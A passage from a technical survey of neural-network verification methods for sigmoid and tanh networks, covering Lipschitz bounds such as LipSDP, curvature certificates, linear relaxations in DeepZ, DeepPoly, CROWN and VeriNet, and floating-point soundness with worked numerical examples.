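Moving everything to one side gives a quadratic expression that must never be negative. Equivalently, a matrix whose entries are linear in ρ and the multipliers λᵢ must be positive semidefinite. Minimising ρ is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which standard solvers find the global optimum. For 0.1σ(x₁) + σ(0.1x₂), the two neurons can have different multipliers, and the optimum is the exact Lipschitz constant, 0.035, instead of 0.251.

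LipSDP cannot improve the Euclidean bound for the example network. Both of the network's matrices have Euclidean norm √2, so the norm product is √2 · √2/4 = 0.5, which is already the exact Euclidean constant. Converting to ℓ∞ loosens the bound, because the corners of the square are √2 from the origin and a Euclidean constant of 0.5 therefore gives only ±0.707. For n inputs the conversion factor is √n, or 28 for an image with 784 pixels. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) later derived ℓ∞ bounds within the same framework.

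LipSDP has three variants: LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier for each layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one for each neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds one for each pair of neurons. The pairwise constraint in LipSDP-Network is false, although the paper presents this variant as the most accurate. The constraint applies the slope limits to the difference between two neurons' changes as well. If one sigmoid's pre-activation moves from −0.5 to 0.5 and another's moves from 2 to 3, both inputs change by 1, but the outputs rise by 0.245 and 0.072. Because the input changes are equal, any finite slope limit would require the output changes to be equal too, but they differ by 0.173.

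*ECLipsE* (2024) refers to a published counterexample and treats the neuron and layer variants as valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the LipSDP theorem with a diagonal multiplier matrix, which leaves out the terms that couple pairs of neurons.

In the original experiments, LipSDP-Neuron, one of the valid variants, gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods, CPLip and SeqLip, on MNIST digit classifiers with five hidden layers and over 97% accuracy. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues judged the true Lipschitz constants to be close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they used as a lower bound. This norm is not a valid lower bound for sigmoid networks, whose true constants can be far smaller because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4.

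Computing time was the main limitation. For one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5.2 seconds with 500 neurons and 735 seconds with 3,000, so six times as many neurons took about 140 times as long. The largest network, with 500 layers of 100 neurons, took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and about 4 with LipSDP-Layer. It could be handled only by splitting it into blocks of five layers, whose Lipschitz constants were then multiplied. This multiplication brings back some of the looseness of the norm product.

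### Verifying a property with the same constraints

LipSDP compares two arbitrary inputs and ignores the input region. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) uses quadratic constraints to verify a property directly. An input x between −1 and 1 satisfies (x + 1)(1 − x) ≥ 0, and a sigmoid output y satisfies y(1 − y) ≥ 0. Other constraints limit the activation's slopes, and the negated property is also a quadratic inequality. A semidefinite program searches for multipliers showing that these constraints cannot all hold, which would prove the property. Because it constrains output values, the method can account for some of the saturation that a Lipschitz constant ignores.

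Pairs of neurons are legitimate here. The constraint compares one activation function at two points, z₁ and z₂, and the chord between those points does obey the slope limits. In the example z₁ − z₂ = 2x₂, so for x₂ ≥ 0

0 ≤ σ(z₁) − σ(z₂) ≤ (2x₂)/4 ≤ 0.5.

One pairwise constraint gives f ≤ 0.5 without any confusion over x₁. This bound is no closer to 0.48 than the one from the exact Lipschitz constant, so a proof would also need the other constraints. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas report tighter bounds than those of an earlier semidefinite method for ReLU networks, especially on deep networks.

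### Smaller programs for deep networks

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation LipSDP needs. Pauli and colleagues describe it as the least conservative bound available with a polynomial-time guarantee, but polynomial time can still be too long for a large network. Xu and Sivaranjani write that its computation grows exponentially with depth, which seems inconsistent with that guarantee. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports severe scalability problems on the deep and wide networks used in practice, and judges even the improved versions much less scalable than the product of norms.

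Each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so the large matrix in LipSDP is zero except in blocks near its diagonal. *ECLipsE* and its successor by Xu and Sivaranjani eliminate these blocks one at a time, which turns the single large condition into an equivalent chain of small ones. At each stage, the algorithm chooses the multipliers for one layer and passes a "messenger matrix" to the next. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of layers. Because the algorithm looks only one layer ahead when it chooses multipliers, the final constant is a valid upper bound but can be larger than the one from LipSDP, which chooses all multipliers together.

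The 2025 version also gives every neuron its own slope interval. Xu and Sivaranjani prove that a narrower interval never makes the optimum of the full program worse. Their most accurate algorithm solves a small semidefinite program at each layer. Their fastest algorithm resets each positive lower slope to zero and then applies a closed-form formula, so it doesn't use the known positive minimum slope of a sigmoid on a bounded interval.

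EP-LipSDP keeps the optimal LipSDP bound and rewrites the program as an eigenvalue optimisation. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) builds on both approaches to analyse networks that control physical systems, and says that *ECLipsE*'s bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments. These are all better ways of computing L, but they would not change the outcome for the example network, where even the exact L fails.

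### Searching the input region

A Lipschitz constant becomes much more useful when the verifier evaluates the network at several points. Ruan and colleagues built a tool called DeepGO on this idea. For one input variable, each evaluated point y gives an upper bound w(y) + K|x − y| on the output w(x), where K is a Lipschitz constant. Taking the lowest of these bounds at every x produces a sawtooth line above the true curve. The highest tooth is an upper bound on the maximum, and the highest evaluated output is a lower bound. DeepGO next evaluates the point under the highest tooth, and repeats until the two bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance. (The paper describes the mirror image, a search for the minimum.)

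This proves the example property with five runs of the network, compared with 22 slices for interval propagation. The slope intervals showed that only the edge x₂ = 1 matters and that f changes along it by at most 0.145 per unit of x₁. Both corners give 0.381, so the first tooth, at x₁ = 0, reaches 0.526. Evaluating f there gives 0.462 and lowers the teeth to 0.494, at x₁ = ±0.22. Evaluating f at those two points gives 0.458 at each and lowers the bound to 0.476.

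When several inputs vary, DeepGO nests the searches, so each evaluation along the first input requires a complete search over the remaining ones. The errors from each level add up. With ten evaluations at each level, eight inputs would need 100 million runs of the network, although an adaptive version avoids some of them. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepGO as able to handle state-of-the-art networks but limited by the number of inputs that vary.

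The experiments match this description. On six ReLU networks with two inputs, DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds. SHERLOCK, which combines local search with integer programming, took about eight minutes on one of them and almost ten on another, and the SMT-based tool Reluplex finished only two of the six. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex were taken from an earlier publication and measured on a more powerful computer. Ruan and colleagues also analysed image classifiers with up to 19 layers, but varied only eight pixels of a 14 × 14 image. In one case, they found that changing those pixels could lower the network's confidence in the digit 0 from 99.95%, but not below 74.36%.

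They argue that the running time depends on the number of inputs and not on the size of the network, but this is true only for a fixed K. If K is computed from the norm product, it grows with depth, which makes the teeth taller and the search longer. To avoid this, DeepGO can estimate K from the slopes between points it has already evaluated, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. This estimate is justified only in the limit of infinitely many points, so a search that stops earlier can return a false bound. For example, the two corners of the edge x₂ = 1 have equal outputs, so the estimated K is zero. The upper and lower bounds then agree at once, and the search would stop with a maximum of 0.381, although the true maximum is 0.462.

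*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same estimate. Soundness requires a proven constant, such as one from slope intervals.

### Bounding the second derivative

Smooth activations allow another kind of certificate, because their slopes also change at a limited rate. For sigmoid, |σ″| is at most 1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096. Singla and Feizi use such limits to bound the eigenvalues of the network's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. ReLU has no corresponding limit, since its slope jumps from 0 to 1.

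They want the shortest Euclidean distance from an input x₀ to the decision boundary, where a margin m(x) equals zero. Minimising distance subject to m(x) = 0 is hard because m is not convex. Instead they choose a number η and minimise

½‖x − x₀‖² + η·m(x)

over all x. On the boundary the second term vanishes, so the minimum can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. Every η therefore gives a valid lower bound. The Hessian of the expression is I + η∇²m, where I is the identity matrix. If η is small enough relative to the curvature bound, none of its eigenvalues is negative. The expression is then convex, and ordinary optimisation finds its global minimum. Singla and Feizi take the best η in this range. If the minimising point happens to lie on the boundary, the certificate equals the exact distance.

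This happens in the example. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular with squared length 2, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian have absolute value at most 2 · 0.096 = 0.192, and any η from 0 to 5.2 is allowed. At η ≈ 2.72 the minimum is at (0, 1.046), where f = 0.48 exactly, so the certified Euclidean radius equals the true radius, 1.046. The exact Lipschitz constant gives a radius of 0.48/0.5 = 0.96. However, the certificate does not prove the original property, because it covers a disc that excludes the corners of the square.

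On real networks the result depends heavily on depth and training. Singla and Feizi compared their certificates with those of CROWN, a verifier that uses linear bounds on each activation, for sigmoid networks trained on MNIST. The regularised networks had an extra training penalty on the curvature bound:

| Hidden and output layers | Training | Mean radius, CROWN | Mean radius, curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
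| 2 | Standard | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 3 | Standard | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 4 | Standard | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Regularised | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 4 | Regularised | 0.406 | 1.053 |

The curvature certificate collapses under standard training mostly because the bound is loose. For deeper networks, the curvature formula multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, and CROWN could still certify useful radii for the same networks. Training with the penalty reduced the four-layer network's test accuracy from 98.4% to 97.4% and increased its curvature certificate more than 200-fold. CROWN's radius only doubled, so much of the gain probably comes from training the network to suit the curvature bound.

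Much stronger penalties also made exact certificates more common. Tripling the penalty raised the share of inputs with a provably closest boundary point from 2.2% to 44.2% in two-layer networks. Multiplying the penalty by seven raised it from 0.01% to 19.5% in four-layer networks, although their accuracy fell to 95.2%.

Local information also helps here, but only in shallow networks. Restricting σ″ to the values it can take near the input raised the mean certificate of a standard two-layer sigmoid network from 0.501 to 0.585. In deeper networks, the Hessian combines first and second derivatives from different layers, and a straightforward local version gave no significant improvement.

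## Enclosing one neuron between two straight lines

A linear relaxation follows an activation function more closely than a Lipschitz bound does. It consists of a lower line and an upper line that enclose the function for every pre-activation z in [l, u]:

a_L z + b_L ≤ σ(z) ≤ a_U z + b_U.

The box from interval propagation is the special case in which both slopes are zero. For sigmoid on [−2, 2], this box is 0.762 high. Sloping lines can lie much closer together because they rise with the curve. They also approximate how the neuron's output depends on its input, which is information that interval propagation discards.

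Several lines on each side would fit the curve more closely, but most verifiers allow only one to limit the number of combinations. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that if a weighted sum contains p neurons with positive weights and each has two lower lines, there are 2ᵖ ways to combine them into a lower bound on the sum, and later layers multiply the number again. The task is therefore to choose one good line above the curve and one below it, given only l and u.

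### When the chord is a valid bound

Let k be the slope of the chord, (σ(u) − σ(l))/(u − l). If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave on the whole interval, so the chord is a valid lower line and the tangent at any point of [l, u] is a valid upper line. If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex, so the chord is a valid upper line and any such tangent is a valid lower line. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a tool that still uses this chord and tangent pair.

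When zero lies inside the interval, the chord may cut through the curve. A single comparison settles the matter. The chord is a valid upper line exactly when

k ≤ σ′(u),

as Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, state in the first of their lemmas on S-shaped functions. To see why, let h(z) be the height of the chord above the curve, which is zero at both endpoints. Since σ is convex below zero and concave above it, h is concave below zero and convex above it. Suppose that k ≤ σ′(u). Then h is not increasing at u. A convex function lies above its own tangents, and the tangent to h at u is nowhere negative to the left of u, so h ≥ 0 on [0, u]. On [l, 0] h is concave and non-negative at both ends, so it is non-negative in between as well. If instead k > σ′(u), then h is rising as it reaches zero at u, so it must be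 negative just before u, where the chord runs below the curve.

By symmetry, the chord is a valid lower line exactly when k ≤ σ′(l). It can't be both a valid upper line and a valid lower line, because k is the average slope of the curve on the interval and is always greater than the smaller of the two endpoint slopes.

On [−3, 0.5], for example, the chord's slope is 0.164, less than the curve's slope of 0.235 at 0.5, so the chord is a valid upper line even though the interval crosses zero. On [−2, 2], the chord's slope is 0.190, greater than the curve's slope of 0.105 at both ends. The chord is therefore not a valid upper or lower line, and the verifier needs a tangent on each side.

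### Which tangents are valid

An upper tangent must touch the curve on its concave side, at some t > 0, but if t is too close to zero, the line can fall below the curve at negative z. The tangent at zero, 0.25z + 0.5, has height 0 at z = −2, where the curve's height is 0.119.

When l < 0, it is enough to check the left endpoint. On [0, u] the curve is concave, so the tangent lies above it. On [l, 0] the gap between tangent and curve is concave, as before, and it is non-negative at zero. If it is also non-negative at l, it is non-negative throughout. The tangent's height at l increases as t moves to the right, so there is a threshold d at which the tangent passes exactly through the left endpoint. It satisfies

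(σ(d) − σ(l)) / (d − l) = σ′(d).

Every tangent at a point from d to u is a valid upper line. If d is larger than u, no tangent at a point in the interval is valid, and this happens precisely when the chord is valid. For sigmoid with l = −2, d ≈ 0.917.

Another way to find the tangent point d is to compare secants, the lines that join two points of the curve. Among the secants from the left endpoint to each point further right, *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) picks the steepest, which meets the curve again at d. The lowest concave function above the curve is then the straight segment from l to d, followed by the curve itself from d to u. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024) calls this a secant-then-function envelope and notes that every S-shaped function has one.

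The envelope's slope is σ′(d) along the straight segment and then falls to σ′(u). Lemmas in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) prove that slopes outside this range never improve the upper line. An upper line flatter than σ′(u) can be lowered until it touches the curve at u, then turned about that point until its slope is σ′(u), which lowers it further everywhere else. A line steeper than σ′(d) can be turned about the left endpoint in the same way. When the chord is valid, it is the envelope, so only its slope is worth using.

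Lower lines can be derived from upper lines by symmetry. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), an upper line az + b for sigmoid on [l, u] gives the lower line az + 1 − b on [−u, −l]. Lines for tanh can be derived from those for sigmoid by rescaling. Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, an upper line az + b for sigmoid on [2l, 2u] gives the upper line 4az + 2b − 1 for tanh on [l, u].

### The smaller endpoint slope: DeepZ and DeepPoly

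The simplest sloping enclosure avoids tangent points altogether. DeepZ, a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) present in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, uses two parallel lines with slope

λ = min(σ′(l), σ′(u)).

The lower line starts at the left endpoint of the curve, and the upper line ends at the right endpoint:

σ(l) + λ(z − l) ≤ σ(z) ≤ σ(u) + λ(z − u).

The curve's slope is at least λ on [l, u]. Moving right from l, the curve therefore climbs at least as fast as the lower line and stays above it. Moving left from u, it drops at least as fast as the upper line and stays below it.

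The lines are parallel because DeepZ represents the possible values of the neurons by a zonotope, a set described by a centre plus weighted noise terms that each range over [−1, 1]. The neuron's output becomes

λz + μ₁ + μ₂ε, with ε in [−1, 1],

where μ₁ = ½(σ(u) + σ(l) − λ(u + l)) is the intercept of the line halfway between the two, and μ₂ = ½(σ(u) − σ(l) − λ(u − l)) is half their vertical distance. One new noise term can move the output up and down by a fixed amount, but it cannot make the strip wider at one end than at the other.

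On [−2, 2] the smaller endpoint slope is 0.105, and the sigmoid lies between the lines 0.105z + 0.5 ± 0.171. The strip between them is 0.342 high at every z, less than half the height of the box.

DeepZ's slope is optimal in a restricted sense. The area of the strip for a general slope λ is

(σ(u) − σ(l) − λ(u − l))(u − l),

which shrinks as λ grows, so the best choice is the largest λ for which both lines are still valid. The theorem considers only strips whose output stays within [σ(l), σ(u)], the range that interval propagation would give. This condition is what ties the lines to the two endpoints. Without it, parallel lines on [−2, 2] can be more than six times closer together, as the next construction shows, although they then allow outputs from 0.065 to 0.935 instead of 0.119 to 0.881.

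A footnote in the paper defines S-shaped functions with the sign of the second derivative reversed. The sign matters for soundness because, if a function were concave first and convex afterwards, its smallest slope could be in the interior of the interval and could not be determined from the slopes at the endpoints. Sigmoid and tanh are convex first and concave afterwards, so the method is sound for them despite the footnote's error.

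DeepPoly, the verifier from the 2019 paper, can use different slopes for its two lines. It replaces one of DeepZ's lines with the chord when the interval does not cross zero:

- If l > 0, the lower line is the chord.
- If u ≤ 0, the upper line is the chord.
- In every other case, DeepPoly keeps DeepZ's line.

When the interval lies on one side of zero, using the chord as one of the two lines exactly halves the enclosed area, because DeepZ's strip is a parallelogram and the chord is its diagonal. The two verifiers use the same lines when the interval crosses zero.

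DeepPoly's rule depends only on the signs of l and u, so it does not use the chord on crossing intervals, even where the chord is valid. On [−3, 0] its upper line is the chord, with an average height of 0.27. On [−3, 0.01] its upper line has slope 0.045 and an average height of 0.43. On any crossing interval, DeepPoly's upper slope lies outside the useful range described above if |l| > u, and its lower slope does if |l| < u.

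DeepPoly requires every value between the lines to lie in the output interval [σ(l), σ(u)], so the upper line cannot rise above σ(u). But the slope need not be so small to meet this requirement. The steepest valid upper line that ends at the right endpoint has slope min(k, σ′(u)). It stays within the same output interval and is never worse than DeepPoly's line. On [−3, 0.5] it is the chord, with slope 0.164 instead of DeepPoly's 0.045.

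### Tangents through the opposite endpoint: CROWN

CROWN, by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, uses the threshold tangent itself. For an interval that crosses zero, its two lines are

σ(l) + σ′(d)(z − l) above, and σ(u) + σ′(d′)(z − u) below.

Here the tangent at d ≥ 0 passes through the left endpoint, and the tangent at d′ ≤ 0 passes through the right endpoint. The upper line is the chord if d ≥ u, and the lower line is the chord if d′ ≤ l. This fallback is equivalent to the slope test for the chord. On intervals that do not cross zero, CROWN uses the chord on one side and a tangent on the other, and the user can choose where the tangent touches the curve.

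On [−2, 2] the upper tangent touches the sigmoid at 0.917, where the slope is 0.204. The tangent passes through (−2, 0.119), so its equation is 0.204z + 0.527. By symmetry the lower line has the same slope, so the enclosure is 0.204z + 0.5 ± 0.027. The strip is 0.055 high, compared with 0.342 for DeepZ and 0.762 for the box. For tanh on [−1, 1] the same lines become 0.816z ± 0.055.

The equation for d has no solution in elementary functions, so CROWN finds it by binary search. The quantity

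σ(d) − σ(l) − σ′(d)(d − l)

increases with d for d ≥ 0, is negative to the left of the threshold and is positive to its right. Each step evaluates it at the middle of the current bracket and discards one half. On [−2, 2] the search starts with the bracket [0, 2], and eleven steps narrow it to less than 0.001. The threshold depends only on l, so a verifier could also compute it in advance for many values of l and look it up.

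A search that stops after finitely many steps returns a slightly wrong d, and the direction of the error determines whether the line is still valid. CROWN's formula fixes the line at the left endpoint and uses d only to set the slope. If d is too large, the slope is too small. For example, with d = 1 the slope is 0.197, and the line from (−2, 0.119) reaches 0.709 at z = 1, where the curve is at 0.731. A verifier that uses this formula must therefore take the lower end of the final bracket.

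If the verifier instead draws the actual tangent at its approximate d, it must use the upper end, because tangents are valid only from the threshold onwards. The tangent at 1 is 0.197z + 0.534, which equals 0.141 at z = −2 and is therefore above the curve.

Later methods treat the threshold as one end of a range. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) finds limiting tangent points by binary search and leaves the tangent point between them as an adjustable parameter. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) adjusts the slope instead and solves for the intercept. For an upper line with slope a, write

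s = (1 + √(1 − 4a))/2.

Here s is the height of the curve at the tangent point, and the line with slope a has intercept s − a · ln(s/(1 − s)). As a varies, the tangent point moves along the curve, and the steepest line allowed is the tangent through the endpoint. With this formula, a program can change the slope without searching for a new tangent point each time.

### The line with the least area: VeriNet

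With so many valid lines available, a verifier needs a criterion for choosing one. VeriNet, by Henriksen and Lomuscio, minimises the area between the line and the curve on [l, u]. The same paper shows that one of three lines is always optimal. For the upper side they are:

- the chord, if it is valid;
- otherwise the tangent at the midpoint of the interval, if that is valid;
- otherwise the tangent that passes through the left endpoint.

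Henriksen and Lomuscio write the tangent point in the second case as (u² − l²)/(2(u − l)), which equals the midpoint m = (l + u)/2 because u² − l² = (u − l)(u + l).

All three cases have a short proof. The area between an upper line U and the curve is the area under U minus the area under σ, and only the area under U depends on the line. The average height of a straight line over [l, u] is its height at the midpoint m, so the area under U is (u − l) · U(m). The valid upper line that minimises the area is therefore the one that is lowest at m.

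Suppose first that the chord is a valid upper line. Any other upper line must be at least as high as the curve at both endpoints, where the chord meets the curve. It is therefore at least as high as the chord everywhere between them, including at m, so no upper line is tighter than the chord.

Suppose the chord is not a valid upper line but the tangent at the midpoint m is. Any valid upper line must have height at least σ(m) at m, and the tangent has height σ(m) there, so it is optimal.

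If neither line is valid, the midpoint must lie to the left of the threshold d, because every tangent from d to u is valid. Any upper line is at least σ(l) high at l and at least σ(d) high at d. Since m lies between l and d, the line's height at m is at least that of the segment joining those two points of the curve. That segment is part of the tangent at d, which is valid and therefore optimal. ∎

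Henriksen and Lomuscio argue with calculus instead. They first show that if the chord is not valid, the best line must be a tangent, and then write the area as a function A(t) of the tangent point. Its derivative simplifies to

A′(t) = σ″(t)(u − l)(m − t).

σ″ is negative on the concave side, so the area decreases until t reaches the midpoint and increases afterwards. If the midpoint tangent is not valid, the best choice is the smallest t whose tangent is valid.

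On [−2, 2], neither the chord nor the midpoint tangent, 0.25z + 0.5, bounds the sigmoid. VeriNet therefore uses the tangent through the endpoint, which gives the same enclosure as CROWN.

CROWN and VeriNet differ on lopsided intervals. On [−1, 5] both use the chord as the lower line. CROWN's upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at z = 0.488, where the curve is still steep, so the line reaches 1.68 at z = 5, although a sigmoid's output never exceeds 1. VeriNet's upper line is the tangent at the midpoint, z = 2, and reaches 1.20 at z = 5. The area between the upper and lower lines is 2.07 for CROWN and 1.50 for VeriNet. DeepPoly and DeepZ enclose an area of 4.11, only slightly less than the box's 4.35, because they give both lines the sigmoid's slope at z = 5, where it is almost flat.

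### Finding the tangent point by iteration

VeriNet also computes the threshold differently. It starts at z₀ = u. At each step it takes the secant from the left endpoint to the current point and moves to the point on the concave side where the curve has the same slope as this secant:

σ′(zᵢ) = q, where q = (σ(zᵢ₋₁) − σ(l)) / (zᵢ₋₁ − l).

This equation can be solved exactly because the slope of a sigmoid is a simple function of its value. Solving s(1 − s) = q for the larger root gives

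σ(zᵢ) = (1 + √(1 − 4q))/2,

and then zᵢ = ln(σ(zᵢ)/(1 − σ(zᵢ))). For tanh, the corresponding step is tanh(zᵢ) = √(1 − q).

Every point in this sequence gives a valid tangent because none lies to the left of d. The steepest secant from the left endpoint has slope σ′(d), so q is at most σ′(d), and the slope of the curve falls as z increases. Each step also improves the tangent, because to the right of d the secant is steeper than the curve at the current point, so the next point lies further left. VeriNet can therefore stop after any fixed number of steps and still have a sound upper line, without tracking a bracket.

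On [−2, 2] the sequence is 2, 1.068, 0.920, 0.917, so three steps give a value correct to three decimals. Binary search took eleven steps for similar accuracy. The iteration converges quickly because the secant's slope is at its maximum at d and barely changes nearby, so a small error in zᵢ₋₁ produces a much smaller error in q.

### An interval where the curve is concave

On [1, 3] the sigmoid is concave throughout, and its slope falls from 0.197 to 0.045. DeepPoly, CROWN and VeriNet all use the chord as the lower line. Their enclosures differ only in the upper line:

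| Construction | Upper line | Lower line | Enclosed area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.443 |
| DeepZ | 0.045z + 0.817 | 0.045z + 0.686 | 0.262 |
| DeepPoly | 0.045z + 0.817 | 0.111z + 0.620 | 0.131 |
| CROWN | tangent at any point of [1, 3] | 0.111z + 0.620 | 0.078 to 0.172 |
| VeriNet | 0.105z + 0.671 | 0.111z + 0.620 | 0.078 |

DeepPoly's upper line is the tangent at z = 3, so it touches the curve at the right end but is 0.131 above it at the left end, z = 1. The midpoint tangent spreads the error more evenly, with gaps of 0.045 at the left end and 0.033 at the right. CROWN leaves the tangent point free, and a tangent at z = 1 instead of the midpoint would enclose a larger area than DeepPoly does, so the implementation's choice of point matters.

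Another choice is the tangent parallel to the chord. Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that Wu and Zhang's DeepCert tool uses it. On [1, 3] this tangent touches the curve at 1.929, very close to the midpoint, and the enclosed area is only about 0.5% larger than VeriNet's. The difference grows on wider intervals, but a parallel pair has the advantage of fitting the zonotope form. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the midpoint tangent as the lower line for tanh where tanh is convex, and a lower line parallel to the chord for the derivative of tanh, which it also has to enclose.

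On [−3, −1], the lines mirror those in the table. VeriNet's lower line is the midpoint tangent 0.105z + 0.329, and its upper line is the chord 0.111z + 0.380.

A smaller area does not always produce a better bound for the whole network. In an example from the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues, both neurons range over [−2, 2], and a property can be proved with the tangents at the two endpoints, which are DeepZ's lines on this interval, but not with the least-area lines. Henriksen and Lomuscio still found that VeriNet proved robustness for significantly more images than DeepPoly on MNIST networks with 3,000 sigmoid or tanh neurons, and they consider its least-area lines the most likely reason. But the two tools also propagate their bounds differently, and VeriNet can split neurons when a first attempt fails, so the comparison does not show how much the lines alone contributed.

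### Computing cost

All four constructions take little computation for a single neuron. DeepZ evaluates the sigmoid at l and u and gets both slopes from σ′ = σ(1 − σ). Applying the result to a zonotope takes time proportional to the number of noise terms, and each neuron whose interval has positive width adds one more term. DeepPoly also computes the slope of the chord where its rule requires it. CROWN adds a binary search on crossing intervals, while VeriNet adds one or two validity tests and sometimes a few steps of its iteration. Once the pre-activation intervals of a layer are known, the neurons don't depend on one another, so a verifier can process the whole layer in parallel.

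Most of the computation goes into finding l and u for each neuron. For CROWN on a network with m layers of n neurons, the total time grows as m²n³ because of the matrix multiplications, whereas the number of line calculations grows as mn. According to the 2018 CROWN paper, activations without linear pieces take about 20% longer than ReLU. This agrees with its results on the larger CIFAR-10 network, with 2,048 neurons per layer, where tanh took 18% to 25% longer. On a smaller MNIST network, with 1,024 neurons per layer, tanh and sigmoid took 28% to 40% longer, but every run finished in under two seconds.

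## Proving that the lines or curves enclose the function

The bounding lines in the previous section are valid if their coefficients are exact, but a computer stores rounded coefficients, and a rounded line can cross the curve it should bound. For example, the upper line for [−2, 2], printed above as 0.204z + 0.527, has a height of 0.1190 at z = −2, where the sigmoid is 0.1192. The line is also 0.0004 too low at z = 0.917, near the tangent point. A verifier that used these printed coefficients would be unsound.

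In double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, the errors are closer to 10⁻¹⁶. Errors this small seldom change the verification result, but large weights in later layers can magnify them, and a sound method must rule them out.

### Repairing a line

A search for a tangent point can introduce error if it stops early. As described above, it should return whichever end of its final bracket gives a valid line.

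The slope of an upper line can come from any approximate method, because any slope a gives a valid line if the intercept is at least the maximum of σ(z) − az on [l, u]. This maximum can occur only at l, at u, or where σ′(z) = a. The curve has slope a at no more than two points, so there are at most four points to check. For a = 0.204 on [−2, 2], the maximum is 0.52736, so 0.204z + 0.528 is a valid upper line.

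Calculating the intercept also involves rounding. A verifier can set the processor to round each addition and multiplication up or down, so it can round the upper line's intercept up and the lower line's down. Neither rounding direction is safe for the slope when the interval crosses zero, because a larger slope raises the line for positive z and lowers it for negative z. One solution is to treat the stored slope as exact and adjust the intercept to compensate for the slope's rounding error.

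The exponential inside the sigmoid needs separate treatment. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out that the results of C's standard mathematical functions depend on the implementation. Of the libraries they consider, MUSL aims only for a small error in most functions, while CORE-MATH rounds correctly and uses formally verified algorithms. With a library like MUSL, a verifier has to widen every computed value of σ by the library's maximum error.

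### Interval coefficients in DeepZ

DeepZ does not fix the slope at one stored value. Singh and colleagues replace every coefficient of a zonotope, including its centre, with an interval that contains the exact coefficient. They round the lower end down and the upper end up, then add an allowance because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. A sigmoid neuron's output becomes

[λ]·z + [μ₁] + [μ₂]·ε, with ε in [−1, 1],

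where each bracket stands for an interval. The exact strip is one of the many strips that this expression describes, so the expression covers every true output.

Suppose a machine keeps only three decimals. On [−2, 2] the exact values are λ = 0.10499, μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0.17081. The machine stores λ as the interval [0.104, 0.105] and μ₂ as [0.170, 0.171]. The computed upper bound is then 0.5 + 2 · 0.105 + 0.171 = 0.881, just above the true maximum of 0.8808. Rounding every coefficient down would give 0.878, which excludes some outputs that the function can reach.

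The theorem that defines these coefficients has a misprint. It gives the error term μ₂ as ½f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l), but ½ should multiply the whole expression, as it does in the correct formula given earlier. On [−2, 2], the printed formula gives −0.099. Since ε takes both signs, the resulting strip has a half-height of 0.099 instead of 0.171. At z = 2, its upper line is at 0.809, below the sigmoid's value of 0.881.

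Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, restate the formula with the bracket but swap the signs of the two error limits. The lower limit should be −μ₂ and the upper limit +μ₂.

### A certificate from samples

Kochdumper and colleagues use a more general method for their own enclosures. They first fit a line or a quadratic g to the activation function σ, without requiring g to stay on one side of the curve. Then they bound the error e(z) = σ(z) − g(z) on [l, u] by evaluating e at evenly spaced points and calculating an upper limit on how much it can change between them.

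The limit comes from the slope bounds of σ, 0 and 1/4. If the slope of g on [l, u] is between g₁ and g₂, then

−g₂ ≤ e′(z) ≤ 1/4 − g₁.

For the sigmoid, let M be the larger of |g₂| and |1/4 − g₁|. For tanh, 1 replaces 1/4. The error e changes by at most MΔx over a distance Δx, so a spacing of Δx ≤ δ/M keeps the change between neighbouring samples within δ. Adding δ to the largest sample and subtracting it from the smallest gives a proven range for e. Kochdumper and colleagues set δ = 0.001 in their experiments.

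For the line g(z) = 0.204z + 0.5 on [−2, 2], g₁ and g₂ are both 0.204, so M is the larger of 0.204 and 0.046, which is 0.204. The spacing is 0.001/0.204 ≈ 0.0049, which divides the interval into 816 steps. The largest sampled gap between the line and the sigmoid is about 0.0274. The method adds 0.001 to this gap and certifies the strip 0.204z + 0.5 ± 0.0284.

The same guarantee needs far fewer samples. Every point is within Δx/2 of its nearest sample, so the spacing can be doubled, which leaves 408 steps. The sigmoid's slope on [−2, 2] is also at least 0.105, which reduces M to 0.099 and the number of steps to 199. A bound based on curvature needs only 14 steps, because between neighbouring samples e differs from the straight segment that joins them by at most 0.096Δx²/8, where 0.096 is the bound on |σ″| given earlier.

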